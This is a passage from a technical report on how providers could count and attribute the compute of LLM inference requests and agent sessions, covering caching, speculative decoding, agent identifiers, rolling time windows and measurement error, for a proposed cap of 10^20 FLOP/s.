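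Human pauses cause much of this repetition for coding agents. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, cache misses began to appear after five idle minutes, and after an hour almost every request missed the cache. The server processed 5.3 times as many tokens in prefill as were new, though the paper's introduction gives the ratio as 3.8. Counting only new text would therefore miss most of the executed prefill.

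A provider also repeats the computation when it runs several copies of a model, because each copy has its own cache. Nixon and colleagues found that the load balancer kept a user's requests mostly on one copy when traffic was light but spread them over many when it was heavy. If the 1,000 sessions were spread evenly over 20 copies, the provider would compute the system prompt 20 times. The total would rise to 5.6×10^16 FLOP and each session's equal share to 5.6×10^13. The provider should then count each computation separately and divide its FLOP only among the sessions that used that copy's cache.

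Eviction raises a question of responsibility, since one customer's new text can push out text that another customer still needs. Wang and Buyya (2026), in *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches*, propose a system named PrefixShield, which charges each newly computed block once to the customer group that created it and charges nothing for reuse. Each group has a balance measured in blocks:

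new balance = min(β, old balance + ρt) − n

Here t is the time since the last update, ρ is the number of blocks the group earns per second, β is the most it can save up, and n is the number of new blocks. With the standard settings of 40 blocks per second and a maximum of 192, if a group with a full balance submitted the 20,000-token prompt, it would create 1,250 blocks and its balance would fall to −1,058. The group would need about 26 seconds without creating new blocks to clear the debt. PrefixShield never refuses a request because of debt, but when memory runs out it evicts blocks from the most indebted group first.

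Wang and Buyya tested PrefixShield with one customer that repeatedly used four fixed prompts while another flooded the cache with new text. In the largest test, the first customer's cache hit rate was 4.9 percent when the server evicted the least recently used text and 84.9 percent with PrefixShield. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and deliberately limited the cache, so a commercial service might see a smaller effect.

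PrefixShield reduces unfair evictions, but it doesn't charge the recomputation to the customer that caused the eviction. If the first customer's prompt is still evicted, recomputing it creates new blocks, which add to that customer's debt. It also makes sense to count the recomputation toward the first customer's cap on executed operations, because it serves that customer's request. Charging it to the other customer would count operations toward a system that never used the result.

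### Separate caches and different models

A provider can avoid dividing the charge for a shared prefix between customers by giving each customer a separate cache. It may also want to do this for privacy, since a cache hit shortens the wait for the first token, which could reveal that someone else had sent the same text. The prototype by Wang and Buyya looks up prefixes separately for each customer group, although all groups compete for the same memory. They note that reuse between groups would need rules for joint ownership and responsibility, which they do not specify.

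Separate caches make computation easier to attribute but increase the amount performed. If the 1,000 sessions belonged to 50 customers with separate caches, the provider would compute the system prompt at least 50 times, and each customer would be charged for its own computation. If every session had a separate cache, the server would execute all 2.8×10^18 FLOP, and charging each session in full would give the correct total.

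Different models normally need separate caches too, because keys and values depend on a model's parameters. Even versions of one base model fine-tuned for different tasks produce incompatible caches. In *PrefillShare*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy collapsed when a fine-tuned model relied heavily on the base model's cache without being trained to use it. They solved this by using the unchanged base model for prefill and training each specialised model to generate answers from the resulting cache. Accuracy on maths, coding and tool-use tests stayed within 1 percent of ordinary fine-tuning.

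With this method, four specialised models could share one prefill of the 20,000-token prompt instead of each running their own, reducing the total from 1.1×10^16 to 2.8×10^15 FLOP. The equal split still works if it includes the requests to all four models, but the provider also has to log which model performed each part of the work. In Woo and colleagues' system, the base model reprocesses each specialised model's answer before the next one takes over, so two models process the same answer tokens. A cap on each model would count the base model's prefill separately from the answers that depend on it, while a cap on the whole system would include both.

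## Charging for speculative and discarded work

Unlike prefix caching, where many requests use the same computation, speculative decoding makes the server perform some computation that no request uses. The number of tokens a user receives therefore understates the operations the chips executed.

### One step of speculative decoding

Suppose the text so far ends with token D, and a small draft model proposes E, F, G and H next. The main model checks them in one step by processing D and the four guesses as five rows. The row for D predicts the next token, so it tests E. The row for E tests F, and so on. If the main model accepts E and F but rejects G, the server replaces G with the main model's own choice and discards H because it followed G. The user receives three tokens from a step in which the main model processed five.

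Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, designed the test so that drafting doesn't change the probability of any answer. If the main model gives a guess probability p and the draft model gives it q, the server accepts it with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q. After a rejection, the server chooses a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the main model did. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, the draft model might give each 50 percent while the main model gives the first 80 percent and the second 20. The server always accepts the first, accepts the second 40 percent of the time, and otherwise replaces the second with the first. The first token then appears 50 percent of the time as an accepted guess and 30 percent as a replacement, which adds up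 to the main model's 80 percent.

### Operations per delivered token

Let a be the probability that the main model accepts a guess, g the number of tokens drafted per step, and c the draft model's operations per token as a fraction of the main model's. Each step delivers one token of the main model's own, and the nth guess survives only if the main model accepts all of the first n. The average number of delivered tokens per step is therefore

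1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1))/(1 − a)

To deliver them, the main model processes g + 1 tokens, and the draft model adds the equivalent of gc more. Dividing this work by the delivered tokens gives the factor by which operations per delivered token increase:

(1 − a)(gc + g + 1)/(1 − a^(g+1))

With four drafted tokens and a draft model that uses 5 percent as much compute per token as the main model, each step performs as much arithmetic as 5.2 ordinary tokens. If the main model accepts 80 percent of guesses, a step delivers 3.36 tokens, so each delivered token takes about 1.5 times the arithmetic of an ordinary one. If it accepts half, a step delivers 1.94 tokens, and the factor is 2.7. On the 70-billion-parameter example model, the parameter term rises from 1.4×10^11 FLOP per delivered token to about 2.2×10^11 at 80 percent acceptance and 3.8×10^11 at 50 percent.

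Drafting reduces the number of weight reads, because each read yields several tokens. It can therefore reduce a request's energy use even though it increases the number of operations.

The formula assumes that the main model accepts each guess independently and with the same probability. In practice, later guesses tend to be worse. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports acceptance rates of 92, 68 and 38 percent for the first, second and third drafted tokens of one model on difficult science questions. Under the formula's assumption, the third rate would be at least 78 percent. A provider can avoid the assumption by counting the tokens each model processed and multiplying each count by that model's operations per token. The formula is mainly useful to an outsider who knows only how many tokens the user received.

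### Acceptance in real serving engines

Simple drafting methods often copy the wrong passage when predicting agents' text, even though its many repetitions should make it easy to predict. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured rejections for an agent that writes and revises code, using vLLM. EAGLE-3 drafts with a small trained addition to the main model. The other three methods copy earlier text that followed similar words, and the paper's own method, also called AgentSpec, copies only from the same part of the agent's workflow. The last column below shows how many tokens the main model would process per delivered token if every method drafted four tokens per step.

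| Drafting method | Drafted tokens rejected | Processed per delivered token |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 26% | 1.3 |
| EAGLE-3 | 53% | 1.7 |
| SuffixDecoding | 66% | 2.1 |
| N-gram | 89% | 3.4 |

*Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes an agent system that shortens mathematical proofs and drafts three tokens per step. In one 50-second sample with eight to ten active requests, the main model accepted about half of the drafted tokens. At that rate, the main model would process four tokens for every 2.5 delivered, or 1.6 tokens per token delivered. The sample is too short to establish a typical rate.

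The number of accepted tokens alone doesn't determine the operation count. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested five drafting methods on 11 models with SGLang in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*. On conversations with two of Google's Gemma models, the main model checked 16 tokens per step with one method and six with another, but accepted between 3.3 and 3.5 with both. Two providers could therefore deliver the same answer in nearly the same number of steps, while one executed 2.7 times as many main-model operations as the other.

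Some methods draft a tree of alternatives instead of a single continuation. In a test by Liu and colleagues on school-level maths problems, a single line of three guessed tokens delivered 2.25 tokens per step, while a tree of 21 candidate tokens delivered 2.92. For each token delivered, the main model processed about 1.8 tokens with the single line and more than seven with the tree.

Checking the guesses usually takes more time and energy than making them. Liu and colleagues found that checking by the main model took between 42 and 95 percent of the running time in vLLM. Drafting took less than 2 percent when the server copied earlier text, but 47 percent when a 0.6-billion-parameter model drafted for a single request to an 8-billion-parameter model. For dense models, Ma and colleagues measured drafting energy by repeating each run without drafting, and it never exceeded 45 percent of decode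 energy.

Their measurements also confirm that drafting can reduce energy use while increasing the number of operations. The best drafting method for each model saved a median of 54 percent of decode energy with one request at a time, and between 15 and 52 percent with 64 requests. In both cases, drafting gave the main model more tokens to process.

### Why the same answer costs more at quiet hours

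In a lightly filled step, the chip can check drafted tokens while it waits for the model's weights to load from memory. *TableTune* (Malvankar, Castro and Mitchell, 2026) reports that an H100 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 300 tokens per step. Ten requests, each with one regular token and four drafted ones, put 50 tokens in a step, well below this limit. A hundred such requests put 500 tokens in it, so every rejected token delays requests in the batch. Drafting also saves less in a large batch because many requests already share each read of the weights.

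In the vLLM tests by Liu and colleagues, one drafting method made an 8-billion-parameter model 1.73 times as fast with one request but only 1.21 times as fast with 128. Wang and colleagues found that the existing methods were slower than ordinary decoding for the coding agent once the maximum batch exceeded 32 requests. Drafting can also start to increase energy use. Ma and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on an H100 and found that one method that checks 16 tokens per request stopped saving energy between 16 and 32 requests.

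Providers therefore have good reason to draft less when the server is busy. vLLM lets them set the draft length by batch size, and an example in its documentation uses three guesses for batches of up to 64 requests, one for up to 128 and none above that. The table applies the formula to those settings, with the same draft model as before.

| Requests in the step | Drafted tokens | Factor at 80% acceptance | Factor at 50% acceptance |
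|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 65–128 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| More than 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 50 percent acceptance, a 500-token answer on the example model would take about 1.5×10^14 FLOP at night and 7×10^13 at the busiest hour, excluding attention. The answer would be drawn from the same probability distribution both times, and only the number of other customers would differ.

A provider can't reconstruct the draft length from the batch size if software keeps changing the settings. Malvankar and colleagues built a controller that tracks how many guesses the main model accepts and rebuilds the table of draft lengths while the server runs. They also found that different models need different tables. For a mixture-of-experts model, three guesses remained the fastest setting at nearly every load up to 96 requests, because a large batch had already loaded most of the experts that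 the guesses needed. A regulator therefore can't assume that drafting stops at peak hours. *AgSpec* (2026) sets a separate draft length for each agent in a coding pipeline, so even an accurate average for the pipeline could be wrong for individual agents.

DeepSeek's production system chooses how many guesses to check for each request. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drafter that estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted. A scheduler combines these estimates with the current load and sends only the promising guesses to the main model. On live traffic, this made the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model 60 to 85 percent faster for each user than the previous drafter did at the same total throughput. *Hybrid Spark* (2026) describes the scheduler as dividing one checking budget among the whole batch. Your request may get less of that budget if another request in the batch is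 easier to predict, so your operation count can change even when the model and prompt stay the same.

Under this design, drafted and accepted counts are also insufficient, so the log should record how many tokens the server drafted, checked and accepted for each request. If the drafter proposes E, F, G and H but the scheduler drops H, the main model checks only three guesses, but the draft model has already computed H. *ForeSpark* (2026) reports that drafting can grow to 40 percent of a step's duration under such schedulers, because the drafter produces the full number of tokens for every request at every load. vLLM already supplies drafted and accepted counts per request after every step, so recording all three adds little bookkeeping.

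### Drafting for several outcomes in advance

Ordinary drafting has to pause while the main model checks the last set of guesses. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026) avoids the pause by putting the draft model on its own chip. While the main model checks, the draft model predicts several possible results, each with a number of accepted tokens and the token that would follow them, and prepares a continuation for each. If the actual result is among them, the server immediately uses the matching continuation and discards the others. Otherwise it has to draft again or use a faster backup method.

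In tests with Llama models on five H100s, four for the main model and one for the draft model, the method was on average 30 percent faster than the strongest ordinary drafting methods. The draft model does all the additional work. The main model checks no more tokens per step than before, whereas with a tree of guesses it has to check every branch.

That work could become a large part of the total. Suppose the draft model prepares four tokens for each of 20 possible results and uses 5 percent as much arithmetic per token as the main model. Its 80 tokens then take as much arithmetic as 4 main-model tokens, compared with the equivalent of 0.2 tokens in ordinary drafting. At 80 percent acceptance, the factor rises from 1.5 to 2.7. With a draft model of 1 billion parameters and a main model of 70 billion, the pairing in the main tests, it would rise only to about 1.8. An auditor who read only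 the main model's log would miss this work, because it happens on another chip.

### Whether rejected guesses count

The rejected guesses in the example don't belong to the answer's causal graph, at least in the main model. The row for G only tests H, which the server discards anyway, and the row for H could only have supplied a further token. The server uses the rows for D, E and F to deliver three tokens. In general, if the main model accepts n guesses, the server uses n + 1 rows to deliver n + 1 tokens. Aguirre's causal definition would therefore give nearly the same main-model count with drafting as without it, once the provider showed that the remaining rows had no effect.

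For a cap on executed operations, all the drafting done for a request should count toward that request's total. Each drafted token belongs to one request, and drafting speeds up that request's answer, which is the speed the cap is meant to limit. If drafting were exempt, an operator could also describe a parallel search as drafting, keep what it learned from the rejected branches, and report only the accepted one.

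The drawback is that a user's figure would depend on the provider's choice of drafter and on the time of day. If the log records accepted and rejected tokens separately, a regulator can calculate the figure with or without the rejected tokens and allow for the difference when setting the cap's margin.

### Other work that nobody receives

The same principle helps with other undelivered work. Operations should be charged to a request if they contribute to its answer or if its user asked for them, and to the provider otherwise.

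| Work | Who should bear the operations | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Provider | Rows processed and rows holding tokens, per step |
| Recomputation after eviction | Request | Each eviction and the number of tokens processed again |
| Cancelled output | Request until cancellation, then provider | Time of cancellation and tokens processed before and after it |
| Router | Request | Router version, token counts and request identifier |
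| Safety classifier | Provider | Classifier version, token counts and request identifier |

Padding contributes to no answer, so a cap on operations should not count it against any user. If the provider is dividing energy or money, it can split the padding's share equally among everyone in the step. Padding can also make drafting hard to check with hardware counters. For a single request, Ma and colleagues measured about ten operations per byte read from memory, including padding, although one token's arithmetic needs only about one. Adding drafted tokens hardly changed that figure, probably because they occupied rows that would otherwise have been padding. A counter might therefore show almost the same total for a step with one token as for a step with five.

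Eviction can also interrupt a request that is still running. Liu and colleagues restricted their tests of long reasoning to medium batch sizes because long answers can fill the key-value cache and force the server to suspend requests. Suppose the example model has processed 8,000 prompt tokens and generated 400 tokens when the server discards the request's cache. Processing those 8,400 tokens again takes about 1.3×10^15 FLOP, which roughly doubles the request's compute. This work should be charged to the request, as with an evicted prefix.

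Some servers copy the cache to other memory instead. *Optimizing Speculative Decoding for Serving Large Language Models Using Goodput* (Liu, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened when a chip ran out of memory. Swapping takes time but repeats none of the model's arithmetic, so it adds nothing to the request's operation count.

An agent's total should include the compute for outputs it requests and then cancels. Agents commonly search by starting, say, ten attempts at a problem and cancelling nine when the first one succeeds. If each has generated about 500 tokens by then, decode takes 7×10^14 FLOP in total, and a provider that counts only delivered answers would record just a tenth of it. If the server continues generating after it receives the cancellation, the extra tokens should be attributed to the provider. The provider should also be charged for the first run of a request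 that it has to restart after a machine failure, provided that nothing from that run reaches the user.

A router is a model that decides which other model should answer. Its decision affects the answer, so its operations count toward the request's compute. If it sends the prompt to two models and keeps the better answer, both models' operations should count.

It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used by safety classifiers. A classifier that can block an answer affects the result, so it would be in Aguirre's causal graph. But a check doesn't make the user's system more capable, and counting it toward the user's cap would give providers a reason to check less. For the earlier request with 8,000 prompt tokens and a 500-token answer, a classifier with 1 billion parameters would add about 1.7×10^13 FLOP, or 1.3 percent. If a second copy of the main model read the same conversation,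 the check would use about as much compute as the request.

A reasonable compromise is to leave the classifier out of the user's total if it can only allow or block text, and to record its operations separately under the request's identifier. If it also rewrites the answer or returns advice to the main model, it helps produce the answer, so its operations should count toward the request's total.

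## Adding requests into a rate for a session or an agent

Once each request has an operation count, a provider can add up the counts for a session or an agent and divide the sum by time. The provider needs labels to link the requests that belong together, and the resulting rate depends heavily on the length of the period used.

### Identifiers and task trees

A request normally reaches the provider under an account, but one customer may run many agents and one agent may use several accounts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, points out that an OAuth token, the credential that lets software act on a user's account, can't link sub-agents to the agent that created them. The paper proposes separate agent IDs and compares them to the process IDs in an operating system, which make it possible to monitor a program and restrict its resources. A rate cap would likewise have to monitor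 an agent's use of compute and restrict it.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has the closest thing to a common format for such labels. It records each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time and a link to the span that started it, so the spans of one task form a tree. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a question to the coding assistant Copilot produces one span for the agent and, beneath it, a span for each model call and tool use. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the labels these spans can carry.

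| Label | What it links | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Response ID | The user's record of an answer and the provider's log | The provider can't place its operation count in the tree |
| Conversation ID | Requests in one session | The session looks like unrelated requests |
| Agent ID | Calls to the same agent software | The agent's work blends into the rest of the account |
| Parent span | Sub-agents and the task that started them | Sub-agents look like separate agents |
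| Number of candidate answers | Parallel samples in one request | Nobody can tell how many answers shared one prefill |
| Model name | A request and its model's parameter count | The operation formula lacks its main input |

Software can leave out many of these labels and still follow the conventions. The conventions require a conversation ID only when one is available, and developers who manage the conversation history themselves may choose whether to add it. They recommend the response ID but don't require it.

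The software company TinyFish notes in *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* that the agent ID shows which software ran but not who authorised it to act. If 10,000 customers use the same coding agent, all their tasks may carry the same ID. A cap on one running system would need something closer to the instance-level IDs that *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes, which can include an instance's relationships to other instances.

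The conventions are still changing. The repository that now holds them had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* (2026). Some products use them anyway. OpenTelemetry lists Copilot, Codex and Claude Code as coding agents that export this kind of data, and Claude Code sets the conversation ID itself, according to documentation from the monitoring company Honeycomb.

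However, the user's software produces these records and sends them wherever the user chooses. Copilot exports nothing until someone turns the feature on. The provider therefore won't have the task tree unless the user's software sends its labels with each request. Sharing the labels need not reveal what the user wrote, since Copilot's default export omits prompts but includes model names, token counts and durations.

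### Adding up one task

Suppose a coding agent uses the 70-billion-parameter example model to change a program. It starts two sub-agents, asks for three versions of the change in a single request, and sends the result to a smaller model at another provider for review. The table excludes attention.

| Work | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent plans the change | 10,000 | 1.4×10^15 |
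| Sub-agent A searches the code | 40,000 | 5.6×10^15 |
| Sub-agent B examines the tests | 20,000 | 2.8×10^15 |
| Three versions of the change | 8,000 | 1.1×10^15 |
| Review by a 7-billion-parameter model | 10,000 | 1.4×10^14 |
| Whole task | 88,000 | 1.1×10^16 |

Without the links to the sub-agents, the main agent's total would fall to about a quarter of the true figure. The task would look like three separate agents, the largest with half the operations. Losing the reviewer would hardly matter here, but an agent could split its work evenly between two providers, and each would see only half.

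The three versions of the answer share a 5,000-token prompt and are 1,000 tokens each. If the server processes the prompt once, the total is 8,000 tokens. Counting the versions as three unrelated requests would give 18,000, and missing two of them would give 6,000. If the agent had sent three separate requests instead, each would have one candidate answer, and only the parent span would connect the requests.

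Adding up every span would also give the wrong total, because an agent's span and the model calls beneath it can both carry token counts. The provider should add up only the model calls. It also has to subtract cached tokens, which OpenTelemetry includes in the input count and also reports in a separate field.

The same program can appear as one agent or several, depending on the software that runs it. A newer version of OpenTelemetry's conventions adds a workflow span, which groups several agents. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, should report workflow spans because it distinguishes a group from its members. ADK, another framework, uses agents to direct other agents and should report only agent spans. The model calls under the top span add up to the same total in both cases, but a limit applied to each span labelled "agent" would treat the two differently.

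Some projects use their own labels. The web publishing project Drupal gives a parent agent and its sub-agents the same thread tag. This is enough to add up a task's calls, but it doesn't show which agent made each one. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, every program that reads the records has to reconstruct the grouping itself, and developers have already introduced a tag that no existing program reads.

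The legal article *How to Count AIs* notes that a "single" agent is often a collection of instances running on several models. It distinguishes thin identification, which ties each action to a person or organisation, from thick identification, which tells agents apart. Thin identification is enough to add up everything one operator runs, but a regulator would also need thick identification to set separate limits for two of that operator's agents.

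### Choosing the time window

A regulator that knows which requests belong to an agent must still choose the period over which to measure their rate. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre uses the interval between outputs, but an output could be a token, a complete answer or the result of a whole task, and each choice gives a different rate.

The 7,142-token prompt that Luo and colleagues measured with Qwen2.5-7B shows how large the difference can be. For a 400-token answer, prefill produces the first token, and decoding the other 399 takes about 2.67 seconds. The table excludes attention and applies to a user who sends nothing else during the minute.

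| Period | Length | FLOP | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.158 s | 1.1×10^14 | 7×10^14 |
| One decode step | 0.0067 s | 1.5×10^10 | 2×10^12 |
| First second | 1 s | 1.1×10^14 | 1.1×10^14 |
| Whole request | 2.83 s | 1.1×10^14 | 4×10^13 |
| One minute | 60 s | 1.1×10^14 | 1.9×10^12 |

If each token counts as an output, the rate starts at 7×10^14 FLOP/s and drops by a factor of 300 when decode begins. If the complete answer counts as the output, the rate is 4×10^13 FLOP/s measured from the request, but much lower measured from the previous answer if the user spends a minute reading.

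Dividing by the interval between outputs works worst when an agent runs requests in parallel. Suppose two requests like this one share a batch and finish one step apart. Dividing the second answer's 1.1×10^14 FLOP by 6.70 milliseconds gives 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s, about 17 times the peak speed of the chip that ran both. The chip worked on the second answer for almost three seconds, but the calculation includes only the time since the first one finished.

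A rolling window avoids this problem because its length doesn't depend on when answers finish. At any time t, the provider adds the operations executed for all the agent's requests during the last W seconds and divides by W:

R(t) = (1/W) Σ_i F_i(t − W, t)

F_i(t − W, t) is the number of operations executed for request i between t − W and t. The highest value of R is the agent's peak. Under Aguirre's appendix on liability, developers who claim an exemption would estimate their "maximal Inference Rate", which suggests that he means a peak, but he doesn't specify a window.

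Windows that start at fixed times are easier to cheat than rolling ones. Suppose a rule caps the average rate in each clock minute at 10^20 FLOP/s, and an operator runs a system at 1.5×10^20 FLOP/s only from 12:00:30 to 12:01:30. The average in each clock minute is 7.5×10^19 FLOP/s, below the cap. A rolling one-minute window would cover the whole burst and average 1.5×10^20 FLOP/s, revealing the violation.

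The length of the window determines how large a burst the cap allows. A system could run at ten times the cap for six seconds of every minute under a one-minute window, or for six minutes of every hour under a one-hour window. Running at that rate would take about a million H100s at peak speed, so operators with smaller clusters could not do this. A daily average would limit speed the least, since a system could be idle all night and use the saved allowance in the morning.

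Very short windows have the opposite problem. Someone who pastes a long document into a chatbot appears to use most of an H100 when their use is measured over 158 milliseconds, even though the chip does little for them afterwards. A cap measured over a rolling minute seems a reasonable compromise, perhaps with a higher limit on any single second.

### An agent that waits for tools

Coding agents alternate between model calls and tools, and the tools can take much longer than the calls. The typical coding-agent call that Zhu and colleagues recorded takes about 4.9×10^14 FLOP on the example model. If the call lasts five seconds and the agent then waits 55 seconds for tests to run, its rate is about 10^14 FLOP/s during the call and 8×10^12 FLOP/s averaged over the minute.

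The waiting time should count, because a real pause slows the agent down and the purpose of the cap is to slow systems down. If the provider left it out, the rate would measure only how fast the agent thinks when it isn't waiting. If the tool runs an AI model, that model's operations also belong in the agent's total, counted when the chips execute them.

Suppose a main agent directs 1,000 sub-agents that each follow the same routine. If their calls are evenly spread, about 83 run at once and the agent's rate stays near 8×10^15 FLOP/s. If the main agent starts all the calls together, the rate reaches about 10^17 FLOP/s for five seconds and then drops to zero. The average over a full minute is the same in both cases.

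The provider therefore has to add the sub-agents' operations at each moment before finding the peak. Adding their separate peaks would give 10^17 FLOP/s even for the evenly spread calls, about 12 times too much. The length of the window could matter just as much near the cap. About a million of these calls running together would reach 10^20 FLOP/s over a five-second window, but about 12 million sub-agents would be needed to reach that rate over a one-minute window.

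A provider can keep totals for every second and let the regulator calculate longer windows from them. Luo and colleagues do something similar for energy. Their online ledger adds each request's share after every step and settles the measured energy once a second. This takes 47 microseconds per step, or 0.7 percent of the average step time. When a step crosses the boundary between two seconds, the ledger splits it in proportion to the time on each side. For example, if the 158-millisecond prefill began 58 milliseconds before the end of a second, 37 percent of it would count toward that second.

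The ledger would need to count operations instead of joules, but it already reads the schedule needed to count them. Its treatment of time suits a rate cap better than the method Luo and colleagues describe for dividing a continuous service into separate windows. If a request is still running when a window ends, that method counts all of its use in the window when it arrived. With one-minute windows, all the operations of a 20-minute call would be counted in its first minute, and the call would appear 20 times as fast as it was.

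### Dividing by requests or by users

An agent's figure also depends on how the provider divides the compute that a whole step shares. The provider can divide it among requests and then add up each user's shares, or divide it directly among users. Luo and colleagues divide it among requests because the serving software schedules requests, not users.

A decode step of Qwen2.5-7B might serve ten requests, nine from an agent and one from another user. In the H100 measurements, energy per step grows almost linearly with the number of requests. Each request adds about 0.025 joules to a shared base of about 2.63 joules, so a step with ten requests uses 2.89 joules.

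| Division of the shared cost | Agent with nine requests | User with one request |
|---|---|---|
| By requests | 2.60 J | 0.29 J |
| By users | 1.55 J | 1.34 J |

Over a 6.70-millisecond step, the agent's share of the power averages about 390 watts if the provider divides by requests and 230 watts if it divides by users. The agent's own arithmetic is 1.4×10^11 FLOP under both rules.

There is a case for dividing by users when billing. Served separately, the agent's nine requests would use 2.86 joules and the other user's one request 2.66, so sharing the step saves 2.63 joules. Dividing by users gives each of them half of that saving, while dividing by requests gives the agent a tenth and the other user the rest. Someone who considers the two customers equal partners might find the division by requests unfair to the agent's operator.

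That argument has little force for a cap, which is meant to limit how much a system does, regardless of who gains from sharing. Dividing the shared compute equally among users would also reward operators for combining accounts. If ten independent customers each had one request in the step, each would be assigned a tenth of the shared compute. If nine of them then bought access through one reseller's account, their combined share would fall from nine tenths to half, although the chip did the same work.

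Dividing by requests also limits the error from a wrong label. If the provider later discovers that two accounts belong to one agent, it can add their totals without changing anyone else's figures. Had it divided by users, it would have to recalculate every user's share of each step that included both accounts.

For a cap on executed operations, the choice matters mainly for cached prompts. If ten sessions share the 20,000-token system prompt and an agent runs nine of them, an equal split among sessions assigns the agent 2.5×10^15 of the 2.8×10^15 FLOP, while an equal split between the two users assigns it 1.4×10^15 FLOP. Assigning the prompt's entire computation to the session that triggered it avoids the choice.

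## How much error a cap can tolerate

An error in an agent's measured rate matters more the closer the rate is to the cap. A regulator could misjudge the compute rate of a recipe request by a factor of a thousand and still correctly conclude that it is under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. If a system runs just below the cap, a 10 percent error could lead the regulator to conclude that it is over.

### The decision rule

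Suppose a provider measures a rate M, and the true rate is between M/k and M × k. If the cap is C, the system is clearly under it when M × k is less than C, and clearly over it when M/k is greater than C. If M is in the undecided band from C/k to C × k, the provider can't tell from the measurement whether the system is over the cap. The upper end of this band is k² times its lower end. For a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, three values of k give the following bands.

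| k | Clearly under | Undecided | Clearly over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Below 7.7×10^19 | 7.7×10^19 to 1.3×10^20 | Above 1.3×10^20 |
| 3 | Below 3.3×10^19 | 3.3×10^19 to 3×10^20 | Above 3×10^20 |
| 10 | Below 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^21 | Above 10^21 |

A system measured at 6×10^19 FLOP/s is under the cap if k is 1.3, because its true rate is at most 7.8×10^19. If k is 3, the true rate could be anywhere from 2×10^19 to 1.8×10^20, so the regulator can't tell whether the system is lawful.

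The smallest of these values is close to the 30 percent margin in the EU's guidelines on training compute. The other two match the grades that outside researchers give their own estimates. In Epoch AI's public database, *AI models*, training compute figures graded "Confident" are accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" figures within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" figures within a factor of 30. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals, so about one true value in ten may lie outside them.

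Ninety percent confidence may be good enough for a database, but a regulator might want more certainty before shutting down a system. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate that is accurate to within a factor of 3 at 90 percent confidence is accurate only to within a factor of about 5.6 at 99 percent. A factor of 1.3 becomes about 1.5.

A rate usually depends on several uncertain inputs, and multiplying their error factors would make k too large. If two independent inputs are each accurate within a factor of 1.3, the product is 1.69, but both will rarely be that wrong in the same direction, so the 90 percent range for the result is a factor of about 1.45. For more complicated cases, a provider could use the method in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, which draws many random values from a model of the uncertain inputs and takes the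 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.

### Headroom under 10^20 FLOP/s

A session that generates 100 tokens per second on the 70-billion-parameter example model uses 1.4×10^13 FLOP/s, so about 7 million such sessions would reach the cap. If each session also processes 50 uncached input tokens for every output token, it handles 5,100 tokens per second and uses 7.1×10^14 FLOP/s, and about 140,000 sessions would reach the cap. Both estimates exclude attention compute and assume the sessions never pause.

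For an individual user, almost any measurement is accurate enough. If a provider reported a chip's peak speed instead of the operations it executed, it could overstate a lone request's rate 440-fold, but the first of these sessions would still appear to be 16,000 times below the cap.

Few systems can be close to the cap, because reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s running at full speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. If all of it ran at peak speed, it could support about 150 systems at the cap, or about 1,500 at a tenth of the cap (10^19 FLOP/s). Even with k at 10, a regulator would therefore have at most one or two thousand doubtful cases worldwide, and probably far fewer, since most chips do other work.

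An inaccurate measurement makes it hard to prove a violation. With k at 10, a system is clearly over the cap only if its measured rate exceeds 10^21 FLOP/s, which would take about a million H100s at peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's fleet had the capacity of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. One system would have to use most of that capacity before the regulator could be sure it was over the cap.

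The headroom will shrink if the cap stays fixed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If growth continues at that rate, a system that runs at 10^19 FLOP/s and keeps the same share of capacity would reach the cap in about two and a half years. A single chat session would take more than 16 years to reach it.

### Measurement errors and choices of definition

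The errors in the next table occur when everyone agrees on what to count but the provider or auditor counts it incorrectly.

| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treating cached text as newly processed | Typical coding-agent call | 70 times too high |
| Using total instead of active parameters | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 times too high |
| Counting only generated tokens | 8,000-token prompt, 500-token answer | 16 times too low |
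| Losing the links to sub-agents | Coding task with two sub-agents | 4 times too low |
| Omitting attention | Same 8,000-token prompt | 7% too low |
| Omitting attention | Token at a context of 131,000 | 3.5 times too low |
| Inferring active parameters from outside | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | From 3 times too low to 5 times too high |

A provider with complete logs can avoid nearly all of these. The remaining error is the difference between a calculated count and the operations the chips execute. In *Pagoda*, this difference was under 15 percent for four of the five networks tested. Those tests used small devices, so a k of 1.3 is a plausible target for a commercial service but not an established result. An outsider who knows the token counts but has to guess the model's size would have a k closer to 3 or 5.

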